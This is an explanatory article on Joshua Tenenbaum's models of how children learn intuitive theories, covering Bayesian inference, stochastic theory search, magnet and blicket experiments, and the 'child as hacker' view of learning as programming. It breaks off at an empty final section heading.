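# Joshua Tenenbaum on how children build theories: the child as scientist, the child as hacker and the infant's startup software

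## The child as scientist: what Tenenbaum set out to explain

Joshua Tenenbaum is a professor of computational cognitive science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and director of science at the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence. He builds computer models of how people think and learn. His aim is to reverse-engineer human intelligence, which means working out how it functions well enough to build machines that behave in similar ways.

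Much of Tenenbaum's work concerns how children learn a great deal from very little. A child who has met one rabbit can recognise others, and a child who sees some shiny bars stick together can begin to understand magnetism. The few facts children have seen would fit countless conclusions, yet those who grow up in the same culture tend to reach the same, mostly sound ones, as Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012) point out in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*. To explain this, he adopted the idea of the child as scientist from developmental psychology, according to which children build and revise theories of the world much as scientists do, by weighing evidence and experimenting.

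### From Piaget to the "theory theory"

Jean Piaget, the founder of developmental psychology, held that children construct their knowledge from experience, but slowly. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the MIT psychologist Laura Schulz summarized his view that children start from sensations and movements, pass through a great deal of concrete information, and reach abstract representations only at about the age of 12. Piaget thought preschoolers were illogical and "precausal", according to Gopnik (2012), in *Scientific Thinking in Young Children*. Later researchers overturned much of this picture by showing that children know far more than he had supposed. They watched what babies looked at and reached for, and they asked preschoolers focused questions about real things, where Piaget had asked open-ended questions about hypothetical ones.

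In the 1980s and 1990s Susan Carey, Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and other psychologists argued that this early knowledge takes the form of *intuitive theories*. An intuitive theory is a system of concepts and laws, mostly unspoken, that a person uses to explain and predict what happens in one domain, such as magnets, living things or other people's actions. Carey traced how children's ideas about biology change into the school years, while Gopnik and Wellman studied children's understanding of minds. The position was nicknamed "theory theory". According to a project description from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the comparison with science came from earlier cognitive psychologists who had treated adults as creative scientists, and some of these psychologists drew on Thomas Kuhn's work.

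In *Reconstructing constructivism* (2012), Gopnik and Wellman explain how a theory differs from a collection of facts. A theory connects causes, often including ones that nobody can see. Someone who holds a theory can predict what will happen and work out what would follow if she changed something. Theories also change in response to evidence, sometimes in their most general principles.

The comparison also needs evidence about how children learn, since evolution might have supplied knowledge of this form ready-made. In *The origins of inquiry* (2012), Schulz lists practices that scientists in every field share and that she finds in young children. Children infer causes from statistical patterns and suppose unseen causes when something anomalous happens. They explore more when evidence is surprising or ambiguous, test candidate causes separately, and generalise more cautiously when somebody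 has hand-picked the examples. Schulz adds that these practices are not enough for doing science, which also takes detailed knowledge and specialised tools.

### Blickets, beads and a block behind a curtain

Researchers in this field often use a "blicket detector", a box that plays music when certain objects sit on it. In one version, the child sees block B go on the box alone, and nothing happens. Block A alone starts the music, which continues when the experimenter adds B. The child then has to stop the music. It plays only when A is on the box, so removing A will stop it. A child who merely associated blocks with music might remove either one, because both have sat on the box while it played. Gopnik and her colleagues found that children of two, three and four could use such patterns to work out which block was responsible.

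Even infants do something similar. In an experiment that Schulz reports, infants with an average age of 16 months watched two adults press the button on a musical toy, then tried it themselves and got no sound. When one adult had succeeded twice and the other had failed twice, which suggested that success depended on the person, 68% of the infants first handed the toy to a parent. When each adult had succeeded once and failed once, only 29% did so, and the others reached for a different toy.

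Tenenbaum took part in a study of a harder inference, *Going beyond the evidence* (Schulz, Goodman and colleagues, 2008). It tested whether preschoolers who see a few objects interact learn only about those objects, or infer kinds of object and laws relating the kinds. There were four groups of 16 children aged 49 to 64 months. Two of the groups saw that red blocks touching blue ones made a train noise, blue blocks touching yellow ones made a siren noise, and red and yellow blocks did nothing together. The experimenter then produced a new white block. One group saw it set off a blue block, as a red one would. The other group saw a red block set it off, as if it were blue. Finally, the white block went behind a curtain, next to a yellow block, and the siren sounded.

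If white is a kind of blue, this is not odd. If white is a kind of red, it cannot set off yellow, so something else must be behind the curtain. Every child reached behind the curtain once and received the white block, and the measure was whether the child then reached again. Eleven of the 16 children (69%) whose white block had acted like red did so, compared with one of the 16 (6%) whose white block had acted like blue. For the remaining two groups, the researchers changed the laws so that red set off both blue and yellow, while blue and yellow did nothing together. A blue-like white block was now the anomaly, and 50% of the children who had seen one reached again, compared with 6% of those who had seen a red-like one.

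That reversal is strong evidence, because children who were just suspicious of white blocks, or who liked reaching behind curtains, would have reached again equally often in every group. The groups were small, though, and the children had seen the laws at work in a demonstration arranged to make them clear, which they wouldn't get in ordinary life.

### Deanna Kuhn's objection

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn, of Teachers College at Columbia University, has long argued that children do not keep a theory apart from the evidence for it, which is essential to science. In *Developmental Origins of Scientific Thinking*, Kuhn and Pearsall (2000) describe a test with six picture stories. In one, two runners race, one of them in fancy running shoes, and the last picture shows a runner holding a trophy and grinning. The experimenter asks who won and how the child knows. Young children often answered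 "Because he has fast sneakers", which is a reason to expect a win, not evidence that it happened. On average, the 15 four-year-olds cited evidence in 1.40 of the six stories and the 16 six-year-olds in 3.50, while all eight adults cited it in every story.

Older children have trouble designing tests, and many adults do no better. In *What is Scientific Thinking and How Does it Develop?*, Kuhn (2010) describes boys aged 10 to 12 using a computer simulation of earthquake risk. The simulation has five features that might affect the risk, including bedrock type and snake activity, and three of them do. Robbie, aged 12, used the sound method of changing one feature while holding the other four fixed. Mark, aged 11, changed all five at once, ended up wrong about three of them, and rated his certainty at 9 out of 10.

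There is some evidence on the other side. Sodian, Zaitchik and Carey asked children how to find out whether an unseen mouse was large or small by leaving food in a box overnight. By the age of seven, most chose a box whose opening only a small mouse could fit through over one that any mouse could enter. Kuhn and Pearsall argue that this choice shows good strategy but does not necessarily show that the child understands evidence as separate from a theory and bearing on it.

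The main reply is that the child as scientist was always a claim about implicit inference. Gopnik accepts that preschoolers may not know they are revising their hypotheses, and adds that the same is true of ordinary adults. Kuhn accepts that young children form and revise theories, but says they "think with their theories, rather than about them". The two sides therefore disagree less about children than about what should count as scientific thinking. Tenenbaum's models require only the implicit kind.

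The reply is incomplete, because Mark also drew false conclusions, besides having trouble describing his method. Preschoolers do isolate causes when the problem is small. In an experiment that Gopnik describes, four-year-olds who had learned that only some beads worked a machine got two new beads hooked together, and they pulled them apart to test each one. Children who had seen every bead work did not. But testing two beads is much simpler than sorting out five interacting guesses about earthquakes, and skill with the beads may not carry over to the harder problem.

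Gopnik has also made the bolder claim that "scientists are big children", meaning that the same mental processes drive both. The philosophical paper *Baby in the Labcoat* argues that this is false. In *Bayesian Models of Conceptual Development*, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2020) also see a tension: if growing up resembles doing science, why is science so hard and unreliable when common sense seems to come without effort?

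### A code for theories and a rule for judging them

In his 2015 lecture *The Child as Scientist*, Tenenbaum called such comparisons metaphors that researchers can formalise. Formalising them requires a precise account of what a theory is and how evidence should change it.

He and his colleagues described theories as written in the *language of thought*, a proposed mental code in which simple symbols combine by rules into complex thoughts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the idea in 1975. Ullman and colleagues write the code as a version of formal logic, with symbols for properties and relations. A law in this code might be "if X is a magnet and Y is a magnetic object, then X and Y interact", and a theory is a set of such laws. A small set of symbols and rules can generate infinitely many theories, just as a grammar can generate infinitely many sentences.

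For judging theories they use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory. For a hypothesis h and evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone looks at the evidence. P(e | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Their product, divided by the total probability of the evidence, is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Schulz illustrates the rule with a coughing child who may have a cold, influenza or lung cancer. The calculation below uses invented numbers and assumes that these are the only possible causes.

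| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a cough | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.480 | 85% |
| Influenza | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.078 | 14% |
| Lung cancer | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 1% |

Only a cold is both common and likely to cause a cough. Cancer is just as likely to cause one but is rare, while influenza is common but, on these numbers, seldom causes a cough.

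The prior favours simpler theories, meaning those that take fewer symbols to write down. Suppose a child has a bag of metal bars that all look alike. Some are magnets, some are magnetic without being magnets, and some are neither. She might begin by sorting them into magnetic and non-magnetic. That theory is short, but it wrongly predicts that two magnetic bars will interact even when neither is a magnet. Adding a separate concept for magnets lowers the theory's prior but raises its likelihood, and after enough play the longer theory becomes more probable than the shorter one. A theory with north and south poles is longer still, but the extra length is justified once she notices that magnets sometimes push each other apart.

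Bayes' rule also gives a reason for curiosity. When the prior favours one hypothesis and the evidence favours another, the two can end up about equally probable, so it makes sense to investigate. Schulz and her collaborators found this pattern in six- and seven-year-olds who held different theories of balance. Some wrongly believed that every object balances at its geometric centre. When these children saw a lopsided block balance at its centre of mass, they explored it and ignored a new toy. Children who already understood the role of mass preferred the toy. When the block appeared to balance at its geometric centre, the two groups' preferences switched.

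Learning can also happen at several levels at once. Ullman and Tenenbaum explain this with bags of marbles. Someone draws six green marbles from one bag, six red from the next and six yellow from a third, then a single purple marble from a fourth. She will now expect every marble in the fourth bag to be purple, because she has learned from the earlier bags that marbles in the same bag tend to be the same color. This is a large part of Tenenbaum's answer to how children learn so much from so little. They learn abstract knowledge from examples, and that knowledge lets them learn more from each later example.

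All of this describes an ideal learner who weighs every possible theory. No child can do that, because there are infinitely many theories. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the *computational* level of explanation, which describes what problem the mind solves and what the right answer would be, from the *algorithmic* level, which describes the steps the mind takes to get there. Ullman and colleagues note that earlier Bayesian work on theories, including Tenenbaum's own, had stayed mostly at the computational level. A learner can use Bayes' rule to score a theory they have already thought of, but not to come up with one.

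### The chicken-and-egg problem

Thinking of a theory is hard because the words for it may not exist yet. Nobody can tell by looking at a single metal bar whether it is a magnet, and north and south poles look the same. "Magnet" gets its meaning from laws such as "two objects interact if both are magnetic and at least one is a magnet". A child therefore needs such laws to learn the concept of a magnet, but she cannot state or understand them until she has that concept.

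Fodor argued that nobody ever learns a truly new concept, so most concepts must in some sense be innate. On his account, learning a concept means framing a hypothesis about what it applies to and then testing it, but only a mind that can already express the concept can frame the hypothesis. It is hard to believe that a concept like "magnetic pole" is innate, but the argument is difficult to fault if learning only means choosing among thoughts the learner can already think.

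Carey rejects the conclusion. In her 2009 book *The Origin of Concepts* she proposes that children *bootstrap*: they first learn a set of symbols by their relations to one another, with little idea of what the symbols stand for, and fill in the meaning later. In her best-known case, counting, a toddler can recite "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds well before she knows that each word names a quantity one larger than the last. Carey described the process informally, and in 2012 Ullman and colleagues could find no formal model of how children learn theories this way. They thought a purely computational account would never satisfy Fodor, because an ideal learner has every concept available from the start. Their answer is a random search algorithm that can introduce a concept before the learner knows what it applies to.

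## Learning a theory by random search

Ullman and colleagues wanted an algorithm that a child could plausibly run, so theirs holds only one theory at a time. It makes a random change to the theory, compares the new version with the old, and usually keeps the better one. This search is *stochastic*, meaning that chance plays a part in it. It belongs to a family of methods called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which statisticians use when there are too many possible answers to check them all. Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum had already tried it on a smaller scale in *Theory Acquisition as Stochastic Search* (2010).

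### How the grammar makes laws

Every law in the model is an if-then statement, such as:

interacts(X, Y) ← f(X) ∧ g(Y)

This means that X and Y interact if X is an f and Y is a g. A child can see whether two things interact, but she cannot see f and g. These are placeholder concepts, symbols that appear in a law before the learner knows which objects they apply to. They are useful because they compress the data. Ten metal bars make 45 pairs. With the right laws, a learner can remember two yes-or-no facts about each bar, 20 in all, and work out which pairs interact.

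A grammar produces the laws through a series of random choices, such as whether to add another law and which conditions to put in each law. The theory's prior is the product of the probabilities of these choices, so it favours short theories, which take fewer choices. If every choice had a probability of one half, a theory that took four choices would have a prior of 1/16, and one that took eight would have a prior of 1/256.

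The grammar can also take a law from a list of 16 templates, which are common patterns with the relations left blank. One of them is:

F(X, Y) ← F(X, Z) ∧ F(Z, Y)

With "is a" in all three places, this template becomes the law of transitivity: if a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a canary is an animal. With "has a" in the first and last places, it becomes a law of inheritance, so canaries have whatever birds have. Without templates, the search would spend most of its time on laws that are grammatical but useless. Ullman and colleagues found templates crucial for learning in a reasonable time.

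### One search inside another

The learner scores a theory T by its posterior probability, P(T | D), where D is the data. When the learner compares two theories, the divisor in Bayes' rule, P(D), cancels out, leaving only the prior and the likelihood.

The likelihood is hard to work out because laws alone are not enough to predict anything about particular objects. The learner must decide which bars are f's and which are g's before using "Every f interacts with every g" to predict whether bar 1 and bar 2 interact. The algorithm handles this with two loops.

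The outer loop changes the laws. It picks a random part of the theory and uses the grammar to generate a replacement. This may add or drop a condition, swap one concept for another, or add or delete a whole law.

The inner loop then searches for the objects that each concept best applies to. It might begin with a random guess that bars 1, 4 and 7 are f's and bars 2, 4, 6 and 8 are g's. It then checks whether taking bar 1 out of the f's makes the data more probable. It repeatedly goes through every bar and every concept like this until the assignment settles. The theory's score depends on the best assignment found, with a preference for assignments that apply the concepts to few objects.

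### Why the search sometimes accepts a worse theory

Once the new theory T′ has a score, the algorithm accepts it with this probability:

min(1, r), where r = [P(T′ | D) / P(T | D)] × [Q(T | T′) / Q(T′ | T)]

The first fraction compares the two scores. The second corrects for the fact that some changes are easier to propose than to undo. Q(T′ | T) is the probability of proposing T′ when the current theory is T. When a change and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed, the second fraction is 1, so the algorithm always accepts an improvement and accepts a theory with half the current score half the time. The 2012 paper has "maximum of 1" here, which must be a slip, since no probability can be greater than 1. The 2010 version correctly has "minimum".

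Accepting worse theories is useful because a theory can be better than all similar theories and still be far from the best. A learner who accepted only improvements would get stuck on such a theory. But learners would never settle on a theory if they kept freely accepting worse ones.

The solution is *annealing*, which gradually makes the search less likely to accept changes for the worse. The algorithm raises r to a power slightly greater than 1 and increases the power a little after every step. Late in the search, when the power has reached 5, the algorithm accepts a change that halves the score only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), but it still accepts a change that lowers the score by a tenth 59% of the time.

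Ullman and Tenenbaum suggest that childhood may follow a similar course, with ideas that are wild and changeable early on and steadier later. The mind might not need a built-in schedule for this, because growing evidence has the same effect. Suppose two theories are equally simple, and ten observations make one half as probable as the other. Ten more observations of the same kind make it a quarter as probable, so the search becomes less likely to switch to it. The parallel is appealing, but many other things also change as children grow up, and any of them might make their ideas steadier.

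### How one concept becomes two

For the magnet simulation, the learner had ten objects: three magnets, five magnetic objects that were not magnets, and two inert objects. It received every true fact about which objects interacted, but no laws and no information about which object was which. The theory it had to find has three laws:

1. interacts(X, Y) ← p(X) ∧ p(Y)
2. interacts(X, Y) ← p(X) ∧ q(Y)
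3. interacts(X, Y) ← interacts(Y, X)

Here p turns out to mean "magnet" and q "magnetic object". In teaching slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the corresponding labels are "schmagnet" and "schmetal", which make it easier to remember that the words get their meaning only from the laws.

The most common route began with law 1, which is short and roughly right. With only this law, the learner does best by calling all eight magnets and magnetic objects p's. It then predicts that all 28 pairs of these objects will interact. Only 18 do: three pairs of magnets, and 15 pairs of a magnet with a magnetic object. The ten wrong predictions are the pairs in which neither object is a magnet.

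Wrong predictions lower a theory's score because the model treats the interactions a learner sees as random draws from all those the theory predicts. Each interaction has a probability of 1/28 under the one-class theory and 1/18 under the full theory. This modest difference multiplies with each observation. The table shows the effect for three magnets and different numbers of magnetic objects, in a simplified calculation where the learner sees each interacting pair once and makes no mistakes.

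| Magnetic objects | Pairs that interact | Pairs the one-class theory predicts | Wrong predictions | How many times more probable the data are under the full theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 21 | 6 | 156 |
| 5 | 18 | 28 | 10 | about 2,800 |

The full theory has a lower prior because it needs two more laws and a second concept. If that made it 100 times less probable at the start (an invented figure), four or five magnetic objects would be enough to make it the more probable theory, but three or fewer would not.

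Ullman and colleagues ran 70 simulated searches for each of several mixtures of objects. With one or two magnetic objects, most searches ended with the one-class theory, which treats any missing interaction as noise. The full theory became more common as the number of magnetic objects rose. When there was only one magnet, the most common result was a theory with two classes, in which objects interact across classes but not within them. That theory fits all the interactions in the mixture because the single magnet has no other magnet to interact with.

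When the learner moves from law 1 to the full theory, p shrinks to only the magnets, and q covers the rest. Carey had described similar changes in children, in which one concept splits into two.

### Whether the concepts are really new

The two loops also correspond to the two stages of Carey's bootstrapping. The outer loop sets up the relations between symbols, and the inner loop fills in the symbols' meaning. Ullman and colleagues call their algorithm an instance of her proposal, "albeit a very simple one".

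They concede that Fodor's scepticism is justified for an ideal learner, who only moves probability from some theories to others. But a real learner has never considered most of those theories. The algorithm can begin with no laws and no concepts that apply to anything, and end with both. In their later review, Ullman and Tenenbaum compare this to language: a child's ability to understand English does not mean that Shakespeare came up with nothing new when he wrote "O brave new world".

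A follower of Fodor could reply that the grammar contains the blank symbols from the start, along with every way of combining them. Fodor is right that the learner gains no new concept if having a concept only requires being able to express it, but wrong if it also requires using the concept to explain something. Either way, the simulation solves the chicken-and-egg problem in a small case, because the learner acquires a law and the concepts in it together.

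### Plateaus, jumps and failures

Ullman and colleagues tested the algorithm on two subjects. The first was taxonomy, with seven categories such as "bird" and "salmon" and seven properties such as "can fly". The correct theory had four laws. The researchers supplied the two that linked the words "is a" and "has a" to hidden relations, and the algorithm had to find the other two, transitivity and inheritance. It found both in 52 of 60 runs of 1,300 steps each, and only one in the other eight. In the second, the magnet simulation, it had to find all the laws. It reached the correct theory or a logically equivalent one in 50 of 70 runs of 1,600 steps each, and only part of the theory in the other 20.

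These are good results for a search through an infinite space, but the learner had a lot of help. The data were complete and free of errors. Each law it had to find fit one of the 16 templates, so it never had to invent a new kind of law. Ullman and colleagues suggest that a learner could create templates by taking a law that worked in one subject and blanking out its particular relations, but their model does not do this.

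In a typical run, the score stayed level for a long time and then jumped. Many theories that differ only slightly from a good one are nonsense, so the search rejects one proposal after another until it happens on a change that helps a great deal. Psychologists who follow individual children closely also see sudden advances, with some backsliding. Progress in the simulations looked smooth only when averaged over all the runs. Ullman and colleagues found that eight of ten runs of the 2010 taxonomy simulation learned both laws, always inheritance first, because transitivity explains little until inheritance is in place. They report that children learn the two in the same order.

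The model implies that theories change for two reasons. More data can change which theory is best, as the table shows. More time gives the learner a better chance of finding the best theory, even when the data stay the same. An ideal learner would need only the data. The model may therefore help to explain why a child can take a long time to solve a problem even after she has seen everything she needs.

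### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Ullman and colleagues contrast their approach with neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. They picture learning as a walk over a landscape where each point is a possible state of knowledge. In a neural network the landscape is smooth, because a slight change to one connection usually changes performance only slightly. The learner can therefore calculate which direction leads to improvement and take a small step that way, a method called gradient descent.

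A small change to a theory can greatly change its predictions. If the learner drops the condition q(Y) from law 2, the theory predicts that magnets interact with everything, including inert objects. There is no version halfway between the two, so the learner has no gradient to follow. Some improvements also require several changes at once, since a new concept has no effect until a law uses it.

The researchers granted that neural networks better explained how learning happens. They still chose the landscape that was harder to search because they thought children need explicit concepts and laws to talk about what they know, make plans and imagine what might have happened. They also wrote that nobody had yet shown a neural network learning new laws and new concepts together as children do, and that gradient methods were no more likely to explain children's learning than to replace scientists.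 They make a strong case that the landscape is rugged, but their claim that children must search it is less secure, because it depends on the assumption that a network cannot acquire this sort of knowledge without storing it as symbols.

### Preschoolers and the unlabelled magnets

Bonawitz, Ullman and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Evidence?*, tested whether children can solve the chicken-and-egg problem. Their first experiment involved 78 children aged about four to six (average 59 months). Each child saw a yellow block and a blue block at opposite ends of a stand, and six identical red blocks that had supposedly lost their yellow or blue covers. Each red block stuck to either the yellow or the blue block and pushed the other away. The child had to say which colour each red block really was, and then predict whether two yellow blocks, two blue blocks, or one of each would stick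 together or push apart.

Two theories fit this evidence. If like attracts like, a block that sticks to a yellow block must be yellow. If like repels like, as with real magnetic poles, the same block must be blue. The child therefore has to work out the law and sort the blocks at the same time.

Three questions with two answers each allow eight possible theories, so if the 75 children in the analysis had guessed, about nine would have chosen each one. Instead, 35 chose "like attracts like" and 15 chose "like repels like". A separate group of 20 children who had seen no evidence gave a wide range of answers, with some preference for sticking.

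The experimenter then showed some of the children a single test with two of the red blocks, which was enough to decide between the theories. For 28 children the blocks behaved like real magnets, and the number who gave the correct theory rose from 6 to 13. For 19 others the experimenter secretly forced the blocks to do the opposite, and the number who chose "like attracts like" rose from 9 to 15. Both increases barely reached statistical significance on a one-sided test. More than half of the children who saw real magnetic behaviour still did not give the right theory, even though they had just seen the answer to one of the three questions.

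In the second experiment, 28 children aged four to six watched an experimenter bump seven blocks together in every possible pair. Some pairs lit up. For half of the children, the pattern was the one that one magnet, three magnetic objects and three inert objects would produce, and nine of these 14 children said there were three kinds of block. For the other half, it was the pattern that four magnets and three inert objects would produce, and 11 of the 14 said there were two kinds. Yet children in the three-kind group sorted the blocks no better than chance.

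Bonawitz and colleagues take this as a sign that children can learn how many kinds there are before they learn which kind each object belongs to, though keeping track of seven blocks may also have overloaded their memory. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the search algorithm, which assigns objects to concepts before it accepts or rejects a new law.

The children's answers in the first experiment closely matched those of a Bayesian model with a built-in preference for sticking. In a 2012 conference version of the study, Bonawitz and colleagues also ran the search itself 20 times, for 2,500 steps each, and the two highest-scoring theories were the two the children favoured. This is evidence that children and the algorithm reach similar conclusions, but only weak evidence that they reach them in the same way, since any good approximation to Bayes' rule should favour the same two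 theories.

A better test would hold the evidence fixed and vary how long children have to think. In 2012 Ullman and colleagues wrote that they were working on such an experiment with Bonawitz. The study in the 2019 paper instead varied the evidence and left the steps of children's reasoning to future work. The prediction about thinking time still appears to have no published test.

### Five boxes and thirteen keys

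A study of older children shows their guesses in more detail. Dolek, Radovanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Think outside the box*, modelled how 100 children aged 7 to 10 tried to open five boxes with 13 keys in five minutes. In a video, a teacher opened the red box with the red key and told the children to match colours. This was misleading, because the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box. The red key happened to satisfy both rules.

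Of the 100 children, 87 began with a key of the matching colour, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Sixty-six opened every box, but only 13 of them consistently applied the true rule when they later chose keys for new boxes. Many more children chose by a visible feature, such as shape or colour.

Dolek and colleagues compared this behaviour with several versions of a Bayesian model. A version that used only formal rules opened the boxes in fewer attempts than the children needed. It was still too quick when the researchers included the possibility of failure through lack of skill, so that it would retry a key that had failed. The model matched the children when one in ten of its new hypotheses was a set of guesses based on resemblance, such as trying a key with a heart on the box with hearts. Both additions seem realistic, as all but four children tried the same key in the same box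 twice in a row. However, the researchers adjusted the model to fit these same children and wrote its list of formal rules by hand. The study therefore shows that formal rules alone do not account for the children's behaviour, but it does not explain how children think of a rule.

The researchers also gave the puzzle to GPT-4, a language model that learned by gradient descent. It needed 13.5 attempts on average, compared with 26.5 for children who opened every box and never fumbled a correct key. It behaved much like the version that used only rules. GPT-4 had an advantage, because it was given a written list of every colour, number and shape, while a child might not notice them all. Still, the result is an example of a neural network finding a hidden rule.

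Dolek and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the idea that children explore by behaving randomly, as in the early stage of annealing. The two views are closer than this suggests, because in their model a guess based on resemblance is still a random draw, with better odds for keys that look like the box. The 2012 algorithm also makes some proposals more likely than others, through its grammar and templates, but it doesn't take into account what the objects look like or where the current theory is going wrong. Ullman and Tenenbaum later agreed that children search with more purpose than that.

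## Learning as programming: the child as hacker

In 2015 Ullman and Schulz, in *Unit 3 Debate*, took opposite sides on whether random changes to a theory could explain where children's new ideas come from. Schulz's main example was her daughter, who at three and a half heard that passengers have to turn off their phones on a plane. The girl had plenty of experience with planes and phones but knew nothing about radio transmission. She immediately explained the rule by saying that "when the plane takes off, it's too noisy to hear".

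Her answer was wrong, but it would have explained the rule if it had been true. She did not suggest that planes and phones both contain metal, or that both come from Ohio, as her grandfather had led her to believe everything does. These ideas fit what she knew equally well, but they don't answer the question. A search that makes random changes would have to go through a great many ideas like these for each one worth considering.

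Schulz argued that children know something about an answer before they find it. A "where" question calls for something like a map, and a "when" question for something like a timeline. Her daughter also knew that she had to explain a conflict, since the phone had to be off while the plane was flying. In Schulz's alternative, which she called "goal-constrained hypothesis generation", the learner first works out what kind of answer would count, and may then search at random among answers of that kind.

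Schulz had some early evidence for this. Children saw a machine with a screen on which a ball either glided up and down or jumped from bottom to top. Some of the machine's controls moved smoothly, and others, such as a drawer, were either in or out. The children never saw which control did what, yet they tended to match the smooth controls with the gliding ball and the in-or-out controls with the jumping one. But they were choosing among controls in front of them, which is easier than thinking of an answer from nothing.

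Ullman conceded that purely random search would not work and described several ways to improve it. Steven Piantadosi had used graphics chips to test roughly a million proposals a second, so perhaps children also reject many bad ideas too quickly to notice. Owen Lewis had written an algorithm that uses a surprising new example to decide which part of a theory to change. Eyal Dechter's program saved useful pieces of earlier solutions and built new ones from them. Ullman had recombined words from existing titles to generate titles for romantic dramas, producing the plausible "Land of Roses" but also "Hunchback of Monte Cristo".

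Schulz liked these ideas but replied that most of them still drew on data or past solutions and did not use the question itself. Old film titles help with inventing a new one, but knowing about other sweets does not help much in explaining how peppermints get their stripes. Someone might guess that a swinging pendulum sprays them on. That is probably wrong but sensible, because a pendulum would produce a regular pattern. None of Ullman's examples explained how a learner uses the question to come up with the pendulum.

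In a lecture for the same course, Tenenbaum was already describing the child as a hacker, meaning someone who modifies code "to make it more awesome", which could mean making it faster, more elegant, or easier to share and combine with other code. He admitted that his group's models fell well short of this. One of them, which Ullman had built, learned about physics from five-second videos of discs sliding like air-hockey pucks. It estimated the discs' masses and the forces between them, but the researchers had supplied Newton's laws of motion, so the model was adjusting an existing program rather than writing new code.

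### Values, techniques and goals

Five years later, Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi developed the idea in full in *The Child as Hacker* (2020). They treat the language of thought as a programming language and learning as writing programs in it. The if-then laws of the 2012 algorithm are one kind of program, but a full programming language can also express procedures, such as tying a knot or cooking a meal, and in principle any computation. Its programs can take other programs as input and rewrite them, so the same language can describe both what a child knows and how she revises it.

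Family relationships are one of their examples. A child hears a long list of facts about who is whose uncle, cousin or grandmother. She can replace the list with a few basic facts and some general rules, such as that a parent's brother is an uncle. The new version is shorter, and she can use it to work out relationships nobody has told her about.

Rule and colleagues use "hacking" in an older sense than breaking into computers. In the early days of computing, hackers started with whatever system was at hand and kept pushing it beyond what had seemed possible. Hacking in this sense involves many values and techniques, and hackers set their own goals.

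The paper lists 16 values for code, which can be accurate, concise, easy to write, fast, efficient, novel, useful, modular, general, robust, minimal, elegant, portable, clear, clever or fun. Modular code consists of parts that a programmer can improve and reuse separately. These values often conflict; the fastest program, for example, is seldom the easiest to write. Real systems therefore often keep several solutions to the same problem. The 2012 algorithm scored theories on only two criteria, how short they were and how well they fit the data.

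There are also ten techniques. The most modest is tuning parameters, or adjusting numbers in existing code, as the air-hockey model did. The most ambitious is inventing a new language. The others are adding functions, moving repeated code into a separate function, testing and debugging, handling errors, measuring where a program wastes time or memory, reorganising code without changing what it does, labelling types of data, and writing libraries of related tools.

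A hacker might decide to make a program faster even though everyone else wants it to be more accurate. She might drop that goal when she gets bored or stuck, and come back to it later. Rule and colleagues suggest that children's learning looks random partly because observers cannot see their goals change. Their account includes goals, as Schulz wanted, but describes the choice of goals as seemingly spontaneous, "even stochastic". It also has no algorithm for getting from a goal to a promising idea, so Schulz's question about the peppermints remains open.

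Rule and colleagues call the child as hacker and the child as scientist "natural companions". A scientist builds causal theories and wants them to be accurate, general and simple. A hacker can do the same, but she also writes programs that don't explain anything, such as a method for adding two numbers, and judges programs by other criteria as well.

### Five ways to add 2 and 5

Addition is the paper's main example because psychologists have studied in detail how young children's methods of adding change. The table shows how each of the five methods that Rule and colleagues discuss works for 2 + 5.

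| Method | What the child counts | Number of counts | What improves | What the child changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything, then recount | 1–2, 1–5, then 1–7 | 14 | (starting point) | (starting point) |
| Keep one running total | 1–2, then 3–7 | 7 | Speed | Adds a function that raises fingers and continues the total at the same time |
| Start from the first number | 3–7 | 5 | Speed, memory | Notices a redundant count and deletes it |
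| Start from the larger number | 6–7 | 2 | Speed, memory | Compares the numbers and swaps them if the first is smaller |
| Remember the answer | Nothing | 0 | Speed | Stores answers and looks them up |

Children pick up the first method from their parents or at school. It is easy to teach and uses only the counting they already know, but they have to count every finger twice. Keeping a running total is faster because they count each finger once, but they make more mistakes. A child who has reached "five" must also remember that she has raised only three of the five fingers she needs for the second number.

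She can then notice that counting up to 2 always ends at 2, so she can start there. To notice this, she has to watch what happens as she runs the program, much as a programmer reads a log of each step. Researchers disagree about how often children use this third method. The fourth method works because 2 + 5 and 5 + 2 have the same answer, which children often use before they properly understand it. It also requires a quick way of telling which number is larger, a skill children develop separately.

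A learner who wanted only a short, accurate program would have no reason to go beyond the first method. It already gives the right answer to every sum within the range the child can count, so none of the others can be more accurate. Most of them also make the program longer, since the running total needs a new function, starting from the larger number needs a comparison, and remembering needs a store of answers. The argument is weaker for the third method, because deleting a redundant count makes the program shorter as well as faster. A learner who already had the running total might take that step just to shorten the program.

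Children also keep their old methods when they learn new ones. The psychologist Robert Siegler and his colleagues found that children choose among their methods for each sum, according to speed, the demands on memory and the risk of error. This fits the idea of a hacker who keeps several solutions, but it is a problem for the 2012 algorithm, which holds only one theory at a time. Siegler's findings came long before the hacker view, so they show that the view can accommodate known facts but do not test it.

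Rule and colleagues do make some predictions:

- Children will often change their beliefs without any new data.
- They may adopt an idea that is less accurate or more complex than another if it is better in some other way, such as being more modular or more clever.
- Their ideas will usually change through an accumulation of small, structured revisions, though dramatic changes are possible.

The 2012 algorithm also keeps revising its theory when the data stay the same, so the prediction that children revise their theories without new data does not set the hacker view apart. The prediction that they may prefer less accurate or more complex ideas is more distinctive. A learner who cares only about brevity and fit might get stuck with such an idea, but would have no reason to prefer it.

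### A search through ways of revising programs

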